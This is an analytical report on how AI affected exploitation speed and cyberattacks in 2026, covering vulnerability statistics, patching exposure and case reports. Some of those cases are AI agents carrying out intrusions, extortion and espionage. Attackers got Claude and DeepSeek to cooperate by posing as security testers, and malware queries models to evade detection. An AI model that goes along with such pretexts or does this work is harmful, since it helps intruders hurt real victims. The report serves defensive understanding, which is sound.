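The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and VulnCheck keeps a much longer one. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks on 61 of them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA's catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how many flaws attackers use, although a listing there is good evidence that a flaw is a real danger.

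Garrity's two main findings on speed seem to conflict. The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29% to 23%. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps explain this.

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
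|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Attackers exploited 38% of the listed flaws within a month of publication in 2025, and 39% in the first half of 2026. The median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 mainly because flaws more than two years old made up a smaller share of the list, so the drop does not mean that defenders have a third less time to patch a new flaw.

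Within that first month, though, the mix changed. Flaws first exploited between one and 31 days after publication rose from about seven a month to more than twelve, while those exploited on or before the day of publication became slightly less common. This is the pattern to expect if AI helps attackers mainly by letting them study a patch and write an exploit quickly. However, it is based on only 75 flaws, and any of them would move to an earlier category if an analyst found an earlier attack.

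Garrity also groups flaws by the half-year in which they were published, and by this measure early exploitation hardly grew. Roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 in the 2024 group and 194 in the 2025 group.

Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports more recent figures from Rapid7, another security company, which tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. On average, attackers exploited them three days after disclosure. The gap between three days and VulnCheck's 80 probably has more to do with the samples than with any change over the summer. VulnCheck's list includes flaws in minor website plug-ins and flaws that had been public for more than four years, whereas Rapid7 tracked only serious ones. Rapid7's figure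 is more relevant to an organisation choosing a patching deadline for an important server exposed to the internet.

Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's catalogue fell in 2025. That time can fall because attackers exploit flaws sooner, but also because CISA's staff list them faster. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed, high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

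### The growth in published flaws

The number of published vulnerabilities has grown far more than the number of exploited ones. Monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE list, add up to 39,718 for 2024 and 47,801 for 2025. The total for January to November 2026 was 106,057, two and a half times that for the same months of 2025. In November 2026, 17,223 were published.

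More vulnerabilities have been published in 2026 than forecasters expected. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, 2026). The number published passed that level in September. If December matches November, the year will end at about 123,000, above the top of the original interval.

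AI is an obvious explanation, and probably the main one for the second half of the year. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave selected partners access so they could repair their software. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Totals then rose every month until November.

But changes in reporting can also produce a surge. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes almost all of the January–April excess over the forecast to two organisations that had greatly increased their output. Reporting changes also affect the figures for 2024 and 2025, because in February 2024 the Linux project began registering thousands of ordinary bug fixes as vulnerabilities. However, the new flaws of 2026 do not look trivial. In Epoch AI's data, the share of published flaws with a high or critical severity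 score was 48% in January 2026 and 46% in November, even though the total had quadrupled.

The claim about attackers depends on how many of these flaws they use. Garrity divides the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities in each half-year by the number published. This ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Over the last six months of that period, exploited flaws increased by 10% and published ones by 45%. Attackers may still catch up, since exploitation often starts months or years after publication and the largest monthly totals came after the period Garrity's data covers.

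Attackers do not seem to have favoured AI-found flaws so far. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Of the 126 that came from Anthropic's programme, attackers had exploited one. AI-found flaws could be more attractive to attackers than others, though, because Google's analysis found that they are more likely to let an attacker run code on a computer remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*).

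### What a few days are worth to a defender

An organisation's exposure to a flaw is the number of days from when attackers have an exploit until the organisation patches the flaw, or zero if the patch comes first.

| Attackers start on day | Organisation patches on day | Exposure in days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| −7 | 15 | 22 |

If attackers start exploiting a flaw on day 1 instead of day 5, an organisation that patches on day 30 is exposed for 29 days instead of 25. Patching on day 15 would cut that to 14 days. The organisation's own delay adds much more exposure than the attackers' new speed does, and the organisation can control only the delay.

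Most organisations are slower than this example. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that the rating agency Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for the rest. For an organisation that patches in 87 days, the same four-day acceleration raises exposure from 82 days to 86, or about 5%. For one that patches on day 6, exposure rises from one day to five, though it remains far safer than the typical organisation.

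Patching a few flaws very quickly makes more sense than patching everything somewhat faster. In its current directive, CISA recommends patching within as little as three days, depending on whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the system is reachable from the internet. Only a small share of published flaws will need patching that quickly. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's sample, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, so a machine could attack them as soon as it found them.

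Zero-days need defences beyond patching. If attackers start exploiting a flaw seven days before it is published and the patch comes out on publication day, even an organisation that installs it at once has been exposed for a week. To limit the damage during that week, organisations can take management pages off the public internet, divide their networks so that one break-in doesn't give access to everything, and watch for unusual behaviour. These measures take longer to set up than a patch, and they work whether or not the attacker used AI.

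### Explanations that do not need AI

Mandiant's average time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025. It had fallen by 31 days by 2021–22, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and by 58 days by 2023, when language models were still weak at exploiting flaws. Since then it has fallen by about six days a year. AI can't have caused the early part of the decline, and the decline hasn't since accelerated in a way that would need a new cause. However, the series stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that alarmed ENISA in 2026.

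Better detection may account for some of the shortening. The measured time ends at the first attack that anyone notices, so it tends to be shorter when more organisations are watching. Garrity lists 79 organisations that were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. CISA was first for only 19 of the 495 flaws, while Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70. Decoy servers have a similar effect because their operators can record attacks that ordinary victims would miss.

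The kinds of flaws in the lists have also changed. Garrity notes that the rise in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 closely follows the growth in entries for WordPress plug-ins, after Patchstack and two other security companies began registering plug-in flaws on a large scale. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, made up a third of VulnCheck's additions in early 2026. A company that registers a plug-in flaw and also monitors customers' websites for attacks on it is well placed to spot exploitation early.

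Old entries distort the delays in a different way. GCVE, a project that compares lists of exploited vulnerabilities, warns that older flaws were added when the lists were founded, not when attackers began to exploit them. It therefore calculates delays only for flaws published since 3 November 2021, when the earliest list started. Including older flaws produces delays of many years that later seem to vanish.

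Publicly available exploit code also saves attackers time. Researchers often publish a demonstration, or proof of concept, to show that a flaw is real, and attackers can adapt it instead of writing their own. In its February report, VulnCheck (2026) found that such code increased significantly in 2025, while attackers exploited only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities. This explanation partly overlaps with AI, since researchers may well have used models to write some of the demonstrations. Defenders' use of AI would then have made attackers faster.

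Criminals have also become faster by organising their work better. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes how one group breaks into a network and hands its access to another. The median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. This fall is much steeper than any in the exploitation data, and Kutscher explains it without mentioning AI. Overall, Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

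### Fast exploits linked to AI in 2026

The argument that AI is speeding up exploitation depends on more recent data. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August 2026, concludes that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It counts 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives growth of almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison.

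As Greig reports, Google attributed the rise to the rapid use of high-risk exploits rather than to a surge in new zero-days. This fits the shift in VulnCheck's list towards flaws that attackers first use in the month after publication. It also fits what language models are good at, because a model can use a patch to locate a flaw, whereas finding a new zero-day means searching the whole program. But Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, said only that it was "possible" that attackers found AI more useful for analysing patches than for discovering new flaws. The statistics show that exploitation increased where AI should help most, but they don't identify which exploits a model wrote.

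Rapid7's researchers are more sceptical, having found AI playing an operational part in 8% of the threat reports they tracked in the third quarter. Christiaan Beek, who leads the company's intelligence work, told Pogorelec that people confuse a real and sharp rise in AI-driven discovery with a surge in exploitation that "hasn't materialized". The 8% is best read as a minimum, since most attacks leave no sign of whether AI was involved. Beek's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Google's 141 flaws, unless the increase had little to do with AI.

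Individual attacks provide more direct evidence. According to Ezra and Zhang, on 31 August 2026 a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack PaperCut, a print-management program common in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They started from an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations. Ezra and Zhang are writing for an investor, but the account comes from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet.

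If nobody had exploited the flaw earlier, this attack would give a time to exploit of about four days, slightly longer than Rapid7's average for serious flaws. The operator started late and then worked extremely fast. Time to exploit includes the days before an attacker takes any interest in a flaw, so it may barely change even when the work itself takes much less time. It also doesn't count victims, and one person reaching hundreds of them is closer to what "industrialising" means.

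AI has also produced at least one zero-day exploit. In May, Google disclosed that a criminal group had used a model to find a logic error that conventional scanners had missed, The Next Web reported. The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google found it first and worked with the software maker. The PHP attacks in October are weaker evidence. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, used them to argue that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or a warning into an exploit, but the leak could have given skilled people enough information to do this without AI.

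An attacker may not even need a leak that detailed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer who tested the danger by having AI agents look for an undisclosed flaw. The agents found it before the public patch, from little more than a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects often discuss a repair among many volunteers before releasing it, and the programmer Simon Willison commented that their embargoes seem incompatible with this speed of discovery. If a criminal found a flaw this way and exploited it before the patch, Mandiant would record a zero-day with a negative time to exploit, although the attacker had only followed up a rumour.

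## Case reports: attacks in which AI use has been documented

Vulnerability statistics can show that attackers have become faster, but rarely whether AI was the reason. AI companies and investigators have more direct evidence, because they can read attackers' requests to AI models or find a server where an attacker has left the AI tools, their instructions and the stolen files. Their reports leave little doubt that criminals and spies use AI in real attacks, and that AI agents do most of the technical work in some of them. People still choose the victims and decide what to do with the stolen data. The reports don't show how common such attacks are.

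### AI as an assistant

Attackers mostly use language models as other people do, to look things up and solve problems in their work, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group combines evidence of Gemini misuse with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. It has seen attackers ask who works in a large company's finance and security departments, which helps them send phishing messages to the right people. One attacker tried to identify the exact computer that a valuable target used.

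State-backed groups have also used AI for more specialised work. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google's analysts think this would have been impractical without AI. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program that probably manages a network of relays, which hide where an attack comes from. In both cases AI shortened the preparation, but people still had to carry out the attack.

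Building tools is also the most common use among the customers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Of these, 67.3% used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the tools worked or reached a victim.

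Some malware can request new instructions from an AI model over the internet while it runs. This can make it harder for security software to recognise than ordinary malware, which arrives with all its instructions. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use such programs in active operations, though it described the technique as still at an early stage.

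The programs use AI in different ways. PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE request code from Gemini that helps them avoid detection. PROMPTSPY, an Android spying program discovered by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contain harmless AI-generated filler code to disguise the harmful part. LONGSTREAM's filler checks for daylight saving time 32 times.

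Malware that depends on a commercial model is vulnerable because the provider can cut off its access. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY, although the program's operators had built in a way to supply new ones. Filler code needs no connection to a model once the attacker has it, so it is probably the more practical use of AI for now. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store and did not report how many victims there were.

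### Agents that carry out most of the steps

Two cases from 2025 drew wide attention to AI agents in cybercrime and espionage. In August, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a hacker who used Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs for the user, to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the campaign hit at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and that the hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

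In November, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the attempts succeeded. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, after the attackers convinced it that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences.

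A percentage like this can understate the human contribution. Choosing 30 organisations worth spying on and judging whether a stolen file is valuable take few commands, but an espionage service gains nothing from an operation if those decisions are wrong.

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig presented JadePuffer. *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as the first ransomware campaign run by an AI agent. The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a database server. It encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. When one login failed, it corrected the problem in 31 seconds.

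Some coverage then described the attack as having no human oversight. Michael Clark, who leads Sysdig's threat research, clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and provided a database login stolen earlier. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the clarification, points out that it doesn't contradict Sysdig's original statement, in which "fully agentic" referred only to the technical work.

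Other attackers divide even the technical work between people and agents. In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools in which some stages showed signs of a person at the keyboard and others of an agent working in a loop. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that the company had not investigated such a hybrid case before.

The closest case to an attack without human involvement comes from Google's analysts, who found an attacker's server exposed to the internet. The server ran a program called exploit_agent, which compares a web application before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and launches it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the analysts had not previously seen attackers automate this work without a human in the loop. The operator seemed interested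 in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a comment in the settings called the program a pilot. The server also held stolen data, but exploit_agent may not have obtained it, because the server contained ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and keeping access as well.

Attackers can use such systems without building them. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, connects a language model the user chooses to a set of agents that search for weaknesses and exploit them. Its developer intended it for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses they find. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that various attackers have used it since at least August. In South Korea, they took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

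In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the break-in the following month. It shows what agents can do to a real company, but it is not a case of criminals using AI.

The most detailed set of criminal and espionage cases comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September and covering December 2025 to August 2026. The table compares its main cases with the earlier ones.

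| Case | What AI did | What people did | Targets and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 (Anthropic) | Helped steal data and extort victims, through a coding tool | One hacker directed the campaign | At least 17 organisations affected |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 (Anthropic) | 80 to 90% of the operation | Set it up and disguised its purpose | About 30 targets, a subset breached |
| JadePuffer, 2026 (Sysdig) | Break-in, encryption and ransom note | Chose the victim, provided servers and a stolen login | One unnamed victim |
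| Russian espionage, 2026 (Anthropic) | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware, sorted stolen data | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the workflows | More than 20 targets; email taken from at least eight |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 (Anthropic) | Nearly all the work in one theft from a software provider | Set goals and ran the extortion | Data of about 200 of the provider's customers |
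| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 (Anthropic) | Searched for new flaws and surveyed networks | Built the system and took part in break-ins | About 50 targets; access or data obtained from at least three |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 (Anthropic) | Surveyed targets, wrote exploits and tools | One person ran the campaign | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |

Anthropic adds that an operation's autonomy does not by itself determine how much harm it does. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its report. An agent lets an attacker do more at once, but the damage also depends on which systems the attacker reaches and what those systems hold.

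### Speed

Attackers who use AI agents often reach their goal within hours. The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The FBI found that in some attacks with ARTEX, intruders took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which lets them change settings and read data that ordinary users can't.

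ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google in which attackers broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and launched a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, they used an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and ready-made instructions for agents. Some of the preparation therefore took place before the six hours began.

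None of these times is especially short compared with the 72-minute median from entry to data theft that ENISA cited, or the 22-second handovers Mandiant reported. The comparison is rough because the measurements start and end at different points, but it suggests that an agent's main advantage is that no specialist has to sit at a keyboard for those three hours, and that the attacker can run several such break-ins at once.

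Microsoft (2026) writes in its *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, that AI has compressed the "security cycle" from days to minutes. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports the company's warning that attackers have gained the advantage over defenders. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, mentions the automation of ransomware attacks as one of the changes. If "minutes" describes typical attacks rather than only the fastest, a security team that responds within an hour would stop most intruders only if they needed more than an hour to do harm.

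Anthropic's investigators link the Russian espionage group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders have long relied on attackers having to do this slowly and by hand. Anthropic says only that attackers can now outpace new detections "at least in theory", and the case doesn't show how often the rebuilt malware got past a victim's defences.

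Agents also make mistakes that a patient intruder would avoid. Google's analysts say current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. They expect the frameworks to get better at avoiding detection. For now, speed helps intruders most against organisations that don't monitor their networks, which were already easy to attack.

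### Volume

The hacktivist in Anthropic's report attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method with small adjustments. The group wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but didn't get it. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies the group breached, so the case is better evidence that attempted attacks have become easy to multiply than that successful ones have.

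Some of the large numbers in these reports come from conventional tools rather than AI. A French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. The search used TruffleHog, an ordinary scanning program, and ten rented cloud computers. AI is more useful for the next stage, when the attacker has thousands of keys to unfamiliar systems and must work out what each one gives access to.

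An attack on a supplier also multiplies victims, whatever tools the attacker uses. ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. From there they collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work, and people would probably have needed longer. But the attack had so many victims because the provider had so many customers. The ransomware attack on an IT supplier in Sweden affected about as many public authorities.

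The FBI's alert has a similar example that calls for more caution. The 13 November version says that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup software, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer accounts). A later text, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says the attack resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so the number of accounts broken into may be lower.

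ARTEX has spread quickly. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that its developer withdrew it on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. However, copies and a paid version remain available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) gives a broader count of 8,427 panels between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the program.

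Some of those panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of panels is not a count of attackers. CISA has responded to incidents involving such tools at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organisations. But in its notice of 5 December, the FBI did not say how many incidents there were, and it stressed that people still pick the targets and supervise the tools.

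### Cost

The hacktivist paid for little or none of the AI behind the campaign. A purpose-built scanner looked for AI access keys that other people had accidentally published, and the campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The owner of a stolen key pays for the attacker's AI use, and the attack looks like the owner's activity. Anthropic says that in every instance the attackers took the keys from its customers and did not breach its own systems.

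Attackers who do pay can choose cheap models. Versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash are the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, and the FBI names low cost as one reason. But the price of the model is probably a small part of what attackers save by using AI. According to Anthropic's analysis, AI mainly reduces the skilled labour each campaign needs, while the amount a criminal can earn from a victim stays about the same.

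The methods in the report suggest that the change is economic. Attackers still got in with stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems, and Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. A company that has dealt with these weaknesses is therefore still much safer than one that hasn't, even if attackers now target both more.

The published cases can't show whether lower costs have led attackers to smaller victims. Schools have little money to pay a ransom, so the attack that Bitdefender described is the kind we would expect if attacks became cheaper. But ransomware groups attacked schools long before they had AI agents. Many of the victims in Anthropic's report are large, including an airline with records on tens of millions of passengers and a company from which the Russian-speaking group took about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to make $1.5 million to $2.5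 million. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so small victims are less likely to appear.

### Skill

Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a French-speaking hacktivist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, which worked on at least four websites. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

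The hacktivist then built a search engine from this material and tens of millions of entries from older data leaks, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Hacktivists are the most active attackers in ENISA's data but have so far done little damage. If AI allows even a few of them to break in and steal data, the damage in Europe could grow considerably without much change in the number of incidents.

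It is harder to tell how much AI added to the hacktivist's abilities, because Anthropic doesn't describe what this person could do before. Other attackers in the report clearly had training. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group studied at a school of computing in Hunan, and one had been an intern at a security company. The Russian operators belonged to a group with years of experience. Attackers like these used AI more to do the work of extra colleagues than to supply knowledge they lacked.

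The Chinese-speaking group also used AI for work that few specialists can do. Its agents searched the software of network equipment for new flaws around the clock, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory. In one month they produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, though models can report flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. Google's analysts complain of large numbers of AI-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't. The group did confirm in its own laboratory several flaws it had found earlier in a product that companies buy to detect intruders.

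There is also some evidence about less skilled attackers. Anthropic's August 2025 report covers "no-code" malware, including a case of someone selling AI-generated ransomware to other criminals. Buyers of ransomware never needed to know how to program, and with AI the seller may not need to either. The report also covers North Korean workers who used AI to help them get and keep IT jobs under false pretences.

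ARTEX extends this to whole attacks. The FBI warns that people with minimal technical expertise can use it to run complex operations against several targets at once. Rented phishing kits also make attacks easier for unskilled people, but they follow fixed steps, while an agent can change its approach when something fails. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that the ability to organise agents now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. Because ARTEX is free and does much of the organising, that ability could soon become a less reliable indicator too.

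Nobody knows what the attackers in these cases, such as the hacktivist and the students, would have achieved in the same months without a model, so estimates of uplift have to come from controlled experiments.

### Criticism of the company reports

People often complain that outsiders can't check AI companies' reports. The National (2026) quotes an anonymous X user who accused Anthropic of publishing unverifiable claims that the media repeat without question. One such post is weak evidence of what experts think, but the complaint has merit, because Anthropic holds the conversations between the attackers and Claude, and outsiders can't recalculate the 80 to 90% figure without them.

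Security specialists received the September 2026 report better. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that they largely applauded it. The report includes indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of attackers' servers, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Martin writes that similar reporting by OpenAI doesn't offer the same in-depth analysis and indicators, but notes that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

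The companies have a commercial interest in the subject too. A report that Claude nearly ran an espionage campaign by itself is both a warning and an advertisement for Claude's abilities. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models and points to the safeguards on Mythos, a conclusion that favours its own products. Google, Microsoft, Sysdig and Bitdefender all sell protection against the attacks they describe. These interests don't make the reports false, and a company that only wanted to promote its product would be unlikely to publish long accounts of thefts committed with it.

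Anthropic says it publishes its cases because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and help other developers, governments and civil society recognise it. It also says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The company notes that its cases "aren't typical misuse", so they may not reflect ordinary cybercrime. Private sharing lets a few partners check the findings, but it doesn't help independent researchers determine how much of an attack the model carried out.

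Parts of the reports have outside support. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described how attackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, the same method Anthropic found in the Russian espionage campaign. This makes it very likely that the campaign happened, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did, because Microsoft couldn't see the conversations with the model.

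When an attacker uses a model that the investigating company doesn't run, the company has to infer AI's role from the evidence left behind. In May, Google disclosed a zero-day exploit that it attributed with high confidence to an AI model, although it didn't believe that Gemini was involved. The code contained long, textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The score is the stronger evidence, because an attacker has no reason to make one up for a flaw that nobody else knows about.

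JadePuffer shows how such inferences can go wrong. Sysdig said it had found keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, which sounded as if several models had run the attack. Clark later explained that the keys were part of what the agent had stolen, so they don't show which model was behind it. This correction came out only because journalists asked, and most company reports are never questioned in that way.

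### Attacks that AI companies cannot see

An AI company's reports leave out attackers who use a rival's service or run a model themselves. Google has a wider view through Mandiant, whose investigators visit victims, but they still have to find traces of AI. A developer with strict safeguards could report less misuse each year simply because attackers had moved elsewhere.

The FBI's findings on ARTEX suggest that this gap is large. The program works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but most of the attackers' installations that investigators analysed used Chinese models. DeepSeek's models are cheap and showed no noticeable resistance when a user presented the attack as penetration testing. Anthropic would therefore miss most ARTEX attacks even if it detected every misuse of Claude. The best downloadable models trail the best commercial ones in capability by several months, but the cases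 so far show that attackers can do plenty of harm without the newest model.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that some supposedly independent criminal AI services relied on commercial models. The companies behind those models can therefore see some of what the services' customers do, although stolen API keys make it harder to tell those customers from ordinary users.

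The known cases also come disproportionately from attackers who made mistakes. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and the French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed server addresses and passwords. More careful attackers are missing from the record, as are many routine attacks, because companies prefer to write about operations that are new or alarming. The reports therefore probably understate how many attackers use AI and overstate how much a typical attacker achieves with it.

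John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, counting the attackers who use AI will soon be of little value, and it will be more useful to measure how much of each attack AI carries out. Rapid7's 8% was a start, but it was a share of threat reports, not break-ins. For a better sample, incident-response companies could record, for every break-in they investigate in a given quarter, whether they found evidence of AI, which steps it carried out and how long those steps took. They would still miss some uses of AI, but the result wouldn't depend on which model the attacker chose or which cases a company wanted to publish.

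## A test case: the refrigeration attacks of October and November 2026

Company reports start from attacks in which someone found AI use, so they can't show whether attackers need AI to operate on a large scale. The refrigeration attacks that Lepassaar mentioned alongside frontier models are a useful check. They reached hundreds of businesses in one night, and no investigator has publicly reported any use of AI in them.

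Lepassaar warned that attacks on badly secured products might follow. "Today it was fridges, tomorrow it could be routers," he said in remarks carried by Digital Journal's *After fridge hacks, home appliances could be next, warns EU cyber chief* (2026), and home appliances could come after that. News Made Clear's *EU cyber chief warns home appliances could be targeted after supermarket hacks* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the same remarks, reports that he wanted manufacturers to build security into their products from the start and acknowledged that this is expensive.

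### Two waves, three weeks apart

During the night of 11–12 October, attackers took over the controllers that run fridges and freezers in French supermarkets. These controllers regularly start a defrost cycle, which warms the cooling coils to melt ice, and the attackers used this cycle to heat the food. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), an analysis by a security company's research team, describes an Intermarché store in Gradignan where a defrost cycle reportedly lasted eight hours and the temperature rose to about 50°C. Some shops had to throw away all their perishable stock. *Iranian hackers turned up the heat on French supermarket freezers, says France* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the French authorities also counted at least 15 fires and tens of millions of euros in damage.

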